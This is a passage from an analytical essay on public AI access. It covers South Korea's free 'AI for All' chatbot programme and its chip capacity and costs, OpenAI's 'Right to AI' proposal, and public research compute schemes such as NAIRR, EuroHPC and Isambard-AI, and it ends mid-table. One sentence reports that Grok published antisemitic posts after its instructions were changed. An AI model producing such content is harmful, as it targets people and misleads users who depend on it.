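Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, did not take part. It has its own model and already offers free AI, and it reportedly thought the tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models would make the return on its investment too low. The government had also dropped Naver from its national model project in January because it doubted whether Naver's model was independent of outside data. Naver, which perhaps has the best existing route to Korean users, will therefore compete with the state-backed services.

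### What "unlimited" can mean with 512 chips

The government is lending the operators 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, 256 to the consortium it ranked first and 128 to each of the other two. The country has 51 million people, so there is about one chip per 100,000 residents. Split equally, each resident would get 0.87 seconds of chip time a day. Nvidia rates a B200 at a little over twice the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so this is equivalent to about 2 seconds of H100 time. OpenAI had 75 seconds a day for each of its users at the end of 2025.

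No one expects all 51 million residents to use the services. Kakao hopes for 5 million monthly users by the end of December and 10 million by the end of 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). SK Telecom's existing AI app, which A.ll will replace, has over 10 million. If 10 million people across the three services used them on a given day, each person would have about 10 seconds of H100 time.

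If each B200 produces 5,000 tokens a second across all the conversations it is handling, and a reply takes 500 tokens, the 512 chips can send 5,120 replies a second, or 18.4 million an hour. If a tenth of the day's use falls in the busiest hour, the chips can serve 184 million replies a day without a queue, about 18 for each of the 10 million users. The assumed speed could be several times too high or too low, because it depends on the size of the model and the length of the conversation. Still, 18 replies a day would be enough for most people who want a recipe or help with a letter.

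An AI agent might generate 50,000 tokens, equivalent to 100 chat replies, while it searches for a flat, compares the results and fills in forms. On the same assumptions, the chips could complete 1.8 million such tasks a day, or one per user every five or six days, with no capacity left for chat.

The size of the models tightens the limit. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, which take up 688 gigabytes at one byte each. A B200 has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory, so four chips can hold the model but leave almost no room for conversations. A standard eight-chip server is more realistic for each copy. At that size, SK Telecom could run 16 copies of its best model for the whole country with 128 chips, or 32 copies with 256.

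The tender obliges the operators to match the government's support with their own money. If they matched it in chips, the total would be about 1,000. KT plans to add its own GPUs and some neural processing units, which are chips built only for AI. Two Korean designers of such chips, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, belong to the KT and Kakao consortia. The government also intends to lend more GPUs, and its planned purchases would give it enough to do so. The OECD's database of national AI policies records a South Korean plan to buy 13,000 GPUs for about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion). At that average price, the state's 512 chips cost about $43 million, or 85 cents per resident.

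"Unlimited" therefore means that the operator announces no quota. When demand exceeds capacity, the operator still has to ration, in three main ways. It can make people wait, so the service slows down at busy times such as nine in the evening. It can answer from a smaller model. KT is building a "token factory" that will send each request to a suitable model, using tokens at least 20 percent more efficiently, according to *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026). In the example above, that would raise 18 replies a day to about 22. Or the operator can restrict heavy tasks, offering chat to everyone but agents only to some people or for some purposes.

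Users who face a queue can come back later, but they may never notice if the service gives them a smaller model at busy times. A woman who asks at a busy hour whether she qualifies for a housing benefit could get a worse answer than she would have got at dawn, and miss the benefit. The ministry could guard against this by requiring operators to show which model produced each answer and to publish their waiting times.

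The trial has so far provided little evidence on any of this. The ministry had planned a beta test for late September, but a closed one began on 16 October, at first with people from the member companies and public bodies (유, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). A launch that brings in several million people in a week might strain 512 chips, but a few thousand invited testers would not.

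### Running costs and the dispute over "free"

From 2027 the government plans to pay part of the cost of running the services, including inference and developing specialised agents. It will reduce the payments as the operators find their own revenue. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*, support can continue until 31 December 2030, two years longer than Bae's promise of free use.

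Kim Won-bae doubts that free AI services will bring in enough revenue. Internet companies could give services away because what they learned about users helped them sell advertising. He argues that conversations with a chatbot may improve the service but do not bring in enough to cover the computing, and that agents cost even more. He also warns that if the operators limit use to save money, the public will blame the ministry that promised a free service. But if the ministry orders them to offer more, it is setting prices and product design for private firms.

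A credit of $10 a month, like the one costed for the United States in the previous section, would cost $6.1 billion a year for 51 million people. In September the cabinet approved $6.3 billion for the science ministry's entire 2027 AI budget, according to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026). A basic chatbot costs far less than $10 a month per person, so the programme is affordable while people mostly chat, but it becomes expensive if the agents succeed.

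At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, two weeks before the launch, Lee questioned whether the service should be free. He said that people place little value on free products and that users should pay something, even if they get it back. *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) reports that the refund might be paid in local currency, a kind of voucher for neighbourhood shops. Lee also suggested giving the public coupons and letting the operators compete for them, because a company that receives a fixed subsidy has no reason to work hard. The next day Bae repeated that the services would be free, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

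Lee is right about the fixed subsidy. An operator paid for being available does best when few people use the service, since each reply costs it money. Coupons would reverse that incentive. The refundable fee is harder to defend. It would do little to limit use, because people who expect the money back will act as if the service were free. It would also put off people who are short of cash or unsure how to claim a refund, who are the people a basic right is meant to serve.

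Coupons also force a choice between the programme's two purposes, providing access to AI and supporting Korean models. Kim Won-bae wants the state to help people obtain AI tools already on the market and to keep special support for vulnerable groups. If the coupons were valid anywhere, many Koreans would presumably choose ChatGPT. That would be compatible with treating access as a right, but it would defeat the industrial policy. If the coupons were valid only at SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, the government would keep its guaranteed market for Korean models, but citizens would have fewer choices.

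### Quality, personal data and responsibility for agents

Bae told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90 percent as good as the paid services of some foreign companies, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A day later he said its quality was on a par with theirs. Neither claim means much without a named test, because a model can match a foreign one in polite Korean conversation and fail at tax law. Kim Won-bae objected in the summer that nobody had publicly verified the services' performance or stability, and a closed beta did not provide that verification.

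Being somewhat behind may not matter for everyday tasks. SK Telecom is developing a way to issue 83 kinds of official certificate through its service, which depends more on a connection to the government's systems than on a high score in mathematics. But users can leave at any time, and foreign chatbots are free too. *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) reports that Pickle, an agent from a Korean startup based in Silicon Valley, gained over 400,000 monthly users within about 40 days of its launch in October. An SK Telecom manager said in October that the company was trying to keep up with the global firms and would release early and improve as customers reacted. This approach is normal for an app but less comfortable for a service that people will see as a government office.

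The useful functions need a lot of personal information. The operators plan to draw on health records, remember past conversations and detect where users are. Lee presents domestic control as the safeguard. He cited a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and said that South Korea should manage and use its own data. Keeping records in South Korea limits what a foreign company can do with them, but it does not protect against misuse by the Korean government or by the operators, whose partners include banks, card companies and a hospital.

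Lee's "data dividend" would increase the flow of data by giving users economic benefits for sharing records of how they use the AI. This fits Bae's aim of better domestic models, but it is an odd addition to a basic right. People who already use AI a lot would receive the most, and poor households would have the strongest reason to sell their privacy. The dividend would also reward people for using computing that the state is subsidising, and some would soon automate their chats to collect more.

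It is harder to decide who is responsible for errors once the AI acts for people. When a user asks SK Telecom's agent to book a table, it phones the restaurant from the user's number, explains that it is an AI acting for that person, and asks about parking or bringing a dog. A booking for the wrong night does little harm, but if an agent files a benefit claim with the wrong income, the claimant may have to repay the money, and it is unclear whether she, the operator or the ministry is at fault. Nam reports that worries about accountability, identity checks and personal data have already led some Korean service providers to restrict AI agents. Kim Won-bae expects people to hold the government responsible for errors because it has promoted the programme as a national service.

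The government plans to introduce the services gradually. They will begin mainly as chatbots with some help on taxes and certificates, and specialised agents for tasks such as booking train tickets will follow from 2027, according to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). NIPA, the state agency for the IT industry, is discussing data protection and safeguards with the three consortia. Delaying the agents is sensible, and it also suits the government because they would be the first services to use up the chips. The spending plans are less reassuring, since Haggard puts the 2027 budget for AI safety technology at $10 million, which is twice the previous year's but only 0.16 percent of the ministry's AI budget.

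### Countries that buy a commercial chatbot

Haggard says that no other government has attempted anything close to AI for All. His essay favours the programme, and the Korea Economic Institute distributes it on behalf of a South Korean research institute, but he is right that no other government has offered its whole population domestic models without a quota. Other governments have taken the cheaper course of arranging access to an existing product, usually for schools.

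Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers. The state and private companies fund it, and its first agreement was with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT made for education. Teachers receive training as well as accounts. In December 2025, El Salvador's government announced a larger scheme with Elon Musk's company xAI to bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

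Buying a finished product spares a small country the cost of chips and models and immediately gives students something close to the best available, but the supplier keeps control of it. In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X after xAI changed its instructions. A school that depended on Grok could only have switched it off. Estonia's approach is easier to reverse because its programme is built around teacher training, so the country can change the chatbot and keep most of what it paid for.

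OpenAI announced that the United Arab Emirates would enable ChatGPT nationwide. In May 2025, many news outlets reported that this meant a free ChatGPT Plus subscription for every resident, but the announcement included no promise to pay for anyone's subscription.

### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI has also asked governments to treat access to AI as something people are owed. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued for a "Right to AI" in an August 2025 article, and the company included the idea in an April 2026 policy paper. In the paper, OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy, electricity and the internet, which people need to take part in a modern economy.

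OpenAI's paper states that the right does not cover unmediated access to the most advanced systems, so a company can put filters, identity checks or a waiting period between the public and its strongest models. Such safeguards are reasonable because a model that can find and exploit flaws in software is dangerous in some hands, and few people would want a right to it without them. But the same exception would permit a purely commercial limit. A developer could keep its best model for customers who pay $200 a month, and a person with a right to AI would have no grounds for complaint as long as she got some access. The supplier decides what the right includes unless a public body decides which systems are too dangerous to offer freely.

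Critics say that OpenAI is asking for a subsidised market. A government that grants a right to AI but has no models of its own will have to pay a company that does, and OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. OpenAI already gives most of its users free access at its own expense, because the free version brings in future subscribers. If a government paid for that access, part of the money would replace what the company now spends, and the public would gain little. South Korea's 21 million free users raise the same problem, except that the state is paying to move them from one supplier to another.

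The argument can be sound even if OpenAI gains from it, just as farmers got electric light from rural lines that also benefited electricity companies. A fairer test of the proposal is whether a government could satisfy the right without buying from OpenAI, for instance by running a model with public weights on its own chips or by using a domestic service like Kakao's. If it could, the right would favour no supplier, and OpenAI would have to compete on price and quality. A law that defined the right as access to "frontier" AI would limit a government to a handful of suppliers.

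## Public computing centres for researchers

Scientists who want to train a model on hospital scans, or study the inner workings of somebody else's model, need computing time, and a free chatbot is of little use to them. Governments have paid for supercomputers since the late twentieth century, mainly for weather forecasting, climate science, physics and nuclear weapons research, and several now do the same for AI. A public research cloud is computing capacity that a government funds or pools and allots to researchers. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, surveyed public computing schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and found that most primarily serve researchers.

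### One request to the American research cloud

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free time on computers owned by companies and federally funded centres. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, coordinates it. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes sample requests to teach applicants. In one marked as excellent, a team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) and 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip to build a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to their own tasks.

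To use the NAIRR Pilot, a team's leader must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists universities, non-profits, federal, state, local and tribal agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Most of the machines are open to non-citizens. The project must involve AI, and the applicant must use an institutional email address, which rules out independent researchers who have only a personal one. NAIRR doesn't fund the research, so the team needs another grant to pay its staff.

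The request runs to three pages at most and covers the scientific goal, the computing and technical support the project needs, and the team's experience. Many applicants go wrong in the computing estimate. The example team plans 200 training runs, each of which should take about 500 hours on an A100, based on its earlier work, for a total of 100,000 A100-hours. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a little under a third of the H100's rated speed. Doing half of the work on A100s takes the 50,000 GPU-hours requested, and the other half fits in the remaining 25,000 if the second chip is twice as fast. Michael and Middelkoop contrast this with a request for 18,000 hours on a machine with four A100s, or 72,000 GPU-hours, which the applicants justify with experiments of 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours each. A reviewer can't tell from that why they need so much.

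At least two reviewers read each request. They judge whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, the method is feasible, the resource estimate is sound, and the team is ready to start, needs NAIRR's machines and has the experience to use them. A matching committee then assigns the successful projects to machines. Every supplier, including companies, has a representative on the committee, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026) by Dahan, Michael and colleagues. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. The committee can offer less time than the team requested, or a different machine.

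The promised waiting time has grown. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page said that requests submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month. The later guidance allows three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts.

The example team wants to use Anvil at Purdue University and Voyager at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. One part of Anvil has 64 A100 GPUs, and 50,000 GPU-hours would occupy all of them for about 33 days. If its application succeeds, the team must use its hours within 12 months, make its results openly available and file progress reports.

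Other applicants want a company's product. In a second example, an applicant asks for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens for a public data portal with a million monthly users. This would cover 50 million input and 75 million output tokens a month for a year. Michael and Middelkoop mark this example as excellent too, although at its quoted prices the monthly bill would be $1,375, not the stated $1,335. A teacher can also apply for a whole class. In a sample course, Jetstream2, a cloud system at Indiana University, would supply the 3,000 GPU-hours that 150 students need for their final projects.

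OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq and SambaNova offer access to models, while Microsoft, IBM and the smaller cloud company Voltage Park offer cloud time. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) puts its contribution at one million H100-hours, equal to 114 chips running for a year. Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" in January 2026. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using government resources and 172 were using industry's, with some using both. A company that pauses its donations can therefore affect a good deal of research.

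### From a task force to an operations centre

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force and plan a national resource. In January 2023, the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to suppliers of computing, data and other resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years. A separate organisation would run the system for $55 million to $65 million a year.

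Congress did not provide the money, but in October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot (NSF, 2024). NSF met the deadline in January 2024 by asking federal centres for time on machines they already ran and companies for donations. The first round gave 35 projects access, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2024 that the machines behind the pilot had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s. But most of the machines were already nearly full with other scientific work, and 87.5 percent of the capacity was in Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was about to retire. CSET also added up the computing time that NAIRR had granted. The total would have been enough for one training run of GPT-3.5, the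 model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but not for one of GPT-4.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that created the pilot, but the pilot continued. His AI Action Plan that July called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to carry NAIRR forward, and NSF invited bids for an operations centre in September 2025. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), but NSF kept it going. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award and would run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

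### What the $35 million pays for

San Diego received $35 million over five years for the operations center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for running the system. The call for bids, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offers one award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* read it that way at the time. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) instead reported $35 million annually for up to five years, which would be $175 million, or five times the actual award.

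The centre will build a single website for requests, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and take over some of the pilot's work. NSF's call rules out using the award to buy or operate the hardware on which researchers run their projects, and leaves the choice of suppliers to others. NSF will review the centre after two years and may renew the award for another five.

The cost of the computing is hard to isolate because NAIRR mostly uses machines that NSF and other agencies funded for science in general. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) gives two figures that indicate the scale of spending. Antypas's office awarded about $245 million in fiscal year 2024 for computing, software, data, networks and training. NSF is also paying for a $457 million computing facility, led by the Texas centre, which should open in fiscal year 2027 and will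 serve all the sciences. Neither sum is a NAIRR budget, and neither includes the company donations.

The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues list contain 1,360 H100-class chips and A100s equivalent to about 285 more, for a total of roughly 1,650 H100-equivalents. As a rough measure of their value, renting that many for a year at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour would cost $29 million. The task force's plan averaged $375 million a year for resources, which could have rented about 21,400 H100s at the same price if all of it had been spent on them.

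The money also depends on annual decisions, since NSF told FedScoop that it would fund the operations centre from its normal appropriations. For fiscal year 2027, the president asked Congress to give NSF $3.96 billion, nearly 55 percent less than the year before, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The request lists AI as a priority, so NAIRR itself might avoid the cuts, but its users are more exposed to them because they need research grants before they can use free computing.

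### Projects, students and the share of requests met

By April 2025 NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to Antypas. That is at most 58 percent. The final share may have been higher, because some requests could still have been under review. A project also counts as approved even if the committee cut its hours in half. Comparing total hours requested and granted would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have published those figures.

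The pilot has kept growing, from over 490 projects in September 2025, by FedScoop's count, to over 800 research projects a year later, according to NSF. Bruch's count for the later date was about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, which is compatible with NSF's figure if it includes classes. NSF has described the number of people only as "thousands of innovators and students". One class can bring in 150 students with 3,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the foundation-model team wants, so a programme that needed a high headcount could reach it with little computing time by favouring courses.

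The proposed CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a basis in law. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House in March 2025, and four senators from both parties introduced a version in April 2026. The House science committee approved its version 29 to 0 in June, according to the committee's Republicans. Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote since. Earlier versions also had bipartisan support but did not pass.

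### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers outright through the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU set up in 2018. EuroHPC and a host country share the cost of a machine and divide its computing time broadly in line with what each paid. A national centre runs the machine. Researchers in countries without a large machine can therefore apply for EuroHPC's share of the time on one in another country.

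Between December 2024 and October 2025, EuroHPC selected 19 AI Factories. Each combines a new or upgraded supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it. The largest of these machines is JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-class Nvidia chips. Its capacity is over 14 times that of the federal machines on NAIRR's list, though JUPITER also has to serve climate science, physics and other fields.

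The AI Factories put more weight on companies than NAIRR does. European start-ups and other small firms can get free computing time through three routes. The smallest offers newcomers up to 5,000 GPU-hours, first come, first served, with access in about two working days. The second offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours to firms that already know how to use a supercomputer. For larger amounts, firms apply by regular closing dates and experts review the applications. Scientists and public bodies have their own calls, in which reviewers judge applications mainly on scientific merit. If the foundation-model team were a European start-up, its 50,000 GPU-hours would just fit the second route, and it would hear back within days instead of months.

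The planned gigafactories are a different kind of project. The European Commission wants up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to support them. Companies and investors in 16 member states had sent in 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. Private partners would put up most of the capital and would expect to sell most of the capacity. Public bodies would get a share of the time in return for public money. How much of a gigafactory would be open to a university laboratory, and at what price, therefore depends on contracts between the Commission, governments and investors. (The case for subsidising companies' computing belongs with vouchers and reserved capacity, which raise the same problem more directly.)

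### Britain, New York and California

The UK's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two publicly funded machines at universities. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 class and opened fully in July 2025. Dawn in Cambridge is smaller and uses about 1,000 Intel chips. Researchers at British universities and public bodies can apply, and so can small companies. The simplest route allows up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months after a fairly light check. Isambard-AI could supply nearly 4,800 such awards a year if it were used for nothing else.

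Larger projects seeking time on the UK's AI Research Resource compete in separate calls, some of which the government ties to its own priorities. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has priority access. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025, goes further by calling for programme directors who are free to pick promising projects and give them large amounts of computing quickly. The government also plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

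Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities and research institutes in New York, began in 2024 with money from the state and donors. Its machines are at the University at Buffalo. The first system had 96 Nvidia H100 chips, and a second has 288 of the company's newer Blackwell chips. Only researchers at member institutions can use them, which makes eligibility easy to check but excludes good scientists at colleges that haven't joined.

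CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, has no chips yet. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, set up a group to design it and report by 1 January 2027, with a preference for housing it within the University of California. Even this planning depended on funding from the legislature. The federal National Science Foundation has announced a $100 million programme for state and regional hubs, which could help other states build something similar.

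The table compares these systems by rated 8-bit speed. The figures cover whole machines, so the share open to AI researchers is smaller.

| System | Owner or host | Main users | Approximate capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal GPU systems on NAIRR's list, January 2026 | US universities and centres with federal funding | US researchers and teachers | 1,650 |
| JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine | EuroHPC and Germany; Jülich runs it | European researchers and firms | 24,000 |
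| One planned EU gigafactory | Public-private partnership | Mainly firms, with a public share | 100,000 to 230,000, depending on the chip |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with government funding | UK researchers and small firms | 5,400 |
| Empire AI, first two systems | Consortium in New York State | Member institutions | 750 |
| CalCompute | None yet | Not settled | 0 |
| Colossus 1 in Memphis | SpaceXAI, a private company | The company's own models and customers | Over 200,000 |

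Colossus 1, the older of the company's two big sites in the Memphis area, alone has more than 120 times the capacity of the federal machines on NAIRR's list. An entire gigafactory would have roughly the same capacity as Colossus 1, but several years later. NAIRR's users mostly do work that needs far less than this, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the shortage holds research back. But no public scheme now operating could give one team enough chips for long enough to train a model like those of the leading companies, even if it served nobody else.

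### Four ways to share out the hours

Suppose a centre has 1 million GPU-hours for the year and 100 eligible teams each ask for 20,000. The centre could meet half of the requests in full or give every team 10,000 hours. An equal split seems fair, but it could waste the hours if each team needs 20,000 to finish training its model. The centre has to choose, and each method favours different people.

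Peer review gives the hours to the 50 teams whose proposals the experts rate highest. It is the best way to reject projects that cannot work, and it forces applicants to think about what they need. It also favours teams with a track record, since NAIRR's reviewers look for experience at a similar scale, which a newcomer can get only by using a large machine. NAIRR's start-up projects address this problem. An applicant fills in a form, gets a decision within two weeks, and has up to three months on one machine to run tests for a full request.

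Under a first come, first served rule, the first 50 teams to apply get the GPU-hours. Nobody spends weeks on a proposal, and the centre needs few reviewers. This is clearly sensible for small requests. At $2 an hour, 5,000 GPU-hours cost $10,000, and several days of professors' time spent writing and reviewing could cost a good part of that. For large requests, the rule favours teams that hear about the call early and have staff free to apply immediately. A lecturer at a teaching college who is too busy to apply until the summer would find no hours left.

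A centre can also put strategic priorities first, as NAIRR partly does with its focus areas, which currently include AI methods for scientific discovery, the interpretability and security of models, and open-source tools. The British plan for programme directors relies more on this method. It lets a centre concentrate hours on one big project that a panel of reviewers would have trimmed, and respond quickly in an emergency. But officials may favour fashionable subjects, well-connected firms or research that does not embarrass them. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards for their independence from government as well as from companies.

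A lottery gives each of the 100 teams a 50 percent chance. None of the computing schemes above uses one, but some research funders do. Since 2022, the British Academy has drawn lots for its small grants among applications that pass a quality check. A lottery removes the advantage of a famous name or a polished proposal, and it avoids ranking projects that reviewers can barely tell apart, such as the 45th and 55th best. It is a poor way to award a huge allocation, where a bad choice wastes half the machine. It also encourages people to enter several weak proposals to improve their odds, unless the centre limits entries and checks quality first.

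A centre can handle requests differently depending on their size. ACCESS, an older NSF programme for general scientific computing, has served more than 2,000 institutions. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). A centre could add a lottery for medium-sized requests that are too large to approve quickly and too similar in quality to rank.

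Researchers may use their allotted computing time poorly. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a network of more than 1,400 GPUs that American universities share. Average GPU utilisation rose from 21 to 31 percent after the network introduced reservations for its A100s, though other changes at the time may have contributed. The network also runs low-priority jobs on idle GPUs and stops them when higher-priority users need the chips. A centre that did the same could offer its spare hours to rejected applicants, at least for work that can be interrupted.

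### Why a grant of computing time is not an entitlement

Unemployment insurance is an entitlement. An official checks whether a worker paid in for long enough and lost the job, without weighing the claim against those of other unemployed people. Reviewers at a research cloud do compare applicants. The foundation-model team could be eligible, have a sound method and need every hour it asks for, and still lose out because the hours have run out or because reviewers preferred other projects.

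The NAIRR pilot sets no upper limit on requests, but it moves a project whose needs exceed the supply to whatever machine can accommodate it "to the extent possible". Argonne's version of the call stays open until the pilot ends or until "all resources have been committed". A successful team has a claim to its hours for a year at most and then has to apply again, so a doctoral student can't count on having the machine for all four years of a thesis.

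The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would make NAIRR more secure, but it would still give users a right to apply for computing power without guaranteeing them any amount. The bill would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year and set up a process for eligible users to request access. Eligibility is wide and includes students, federal employees who need access, and small businesses with federal funding. The bill requires a free tier only "based on available funds and anticipated costs and demand", and it allows NSF to charge some users. It specifies no sum of money, so if Congress appropriated almost nothing, NSF could comply by offering a tiny free tier.

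Governments can also easily cut these programmes. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the AI Research Resource, along with £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project a year later. Researchers who had planned around those machines had no enforceable claim to them. In the United States, the current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling research grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including grants for work on detecting deepfakes. A team that loses its grant may keep its NAIRR hours but no longer have the staff to use them.

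A true entitlement for researchers is possible if it is small. Congress could promise 500 GPU-hours a year to every researcher or doctoral student at an eligible institution who asks, with a simple check that the work is research. That is enough for one of the foundation-model team's 200 training runs. If 100,000 people accepted, they would need 50 million GPU-hours a year, or about 5,700 H100s running continuously, slightly more than all of Isambard-AI. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $100 million a year. The scheme would need safeguards against people claiming hours only to pass them on to a company, and Congress would have to fund it automatically as demand rose, as it does with unemployment benefits. NAIRR's present machines could supply less than a third of the 50 million hours. Unless the government bought more capacity, the guarantee would use up all the hours that larger projects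 now compete for.

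## Whether a shortage of compute holds researchers back

Public research clouds rest on the assumption that scientists would do more or better work with more computing time. Companies have far more of it than universities do. But a laboratory may also lack engineers, data or permission to examine a company's model, and free GPU-hours would not supply any of these.

### The gap between companies and universities

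In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) made an early attempt to measure who gained and who lost as AI research came to depend on GPUs, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as the turning point, when a model trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and made deep learning popular. They used trends at conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without that change. Compared with these estimates, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers per conference each year and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

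These numbers measure the effect of deep learning as a whole. Deep learning raised the value of GPUs, experienced researchers and large private datasets, and big companies had all three. They hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence for the role of compute is the wording of papers, which shows that large firms published more on deep learning than lower-ranked universities did. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of people who understood the method would explain that difference.

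Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, looked at computing power directly. They took 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for computing power when they appeared. Academic laboratories made about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'. The gap in models has grown since. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

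A university that trains no large models may prefer other subjects, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that academic research is more varied than industry research and often needs little compute. They worry more about whether academics can scrutinize large models. Academics who can't train a large model have to study the ones that companies release, so the companies influence what they study. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

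### Researchers' own accounts of their limits

In 2022 CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what held them back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports on 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics. Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute.

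Still, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they had too little compute, although 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. The heaviest users worried most about future shortages. CSET therefore warned that a public supply of large-scale compute might widen existing inequalities, since these users have the strongest reason to ask for more.

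From 2014 to 2023, universities in the top category for research activity had about 71 percent of the users and three-quarters of the computing time on the national systems that NSF supports, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* But these universities also do much of the country's research, so the figures don't prove that the systems favoured them.

The CSET survey probably understates the shortage. The responses came from under 2 percent of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's contact list, which included only people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or worked in AI at a company. Someone who had left the field because they lacked GPUs was unlikely to be on it. One respondent deliberately chose projects that a lack of compute would not block. Someone who adapts this way can truthfully report no shortage, even though they would do different work if they had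 a cluster. The survey also took place months before ChatGPT appeared and much of the field turned to large language models.

Academics and industry researchers in the survey reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding project. This can be consistent with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS because GPU-hours don't measure the speed of the chip. An hour on an A100 provides more than four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an hour on an RTX 3090, a desktop card common in universities.

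In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions which chips they could use (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 percent rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and recruiting through social media and word of mouth may have attracted people with complaints.

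They then estimated how long several well-known models would take to train on such hardware, by timing a few training steps and multiplying. The table gives their best times for four sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models.

| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
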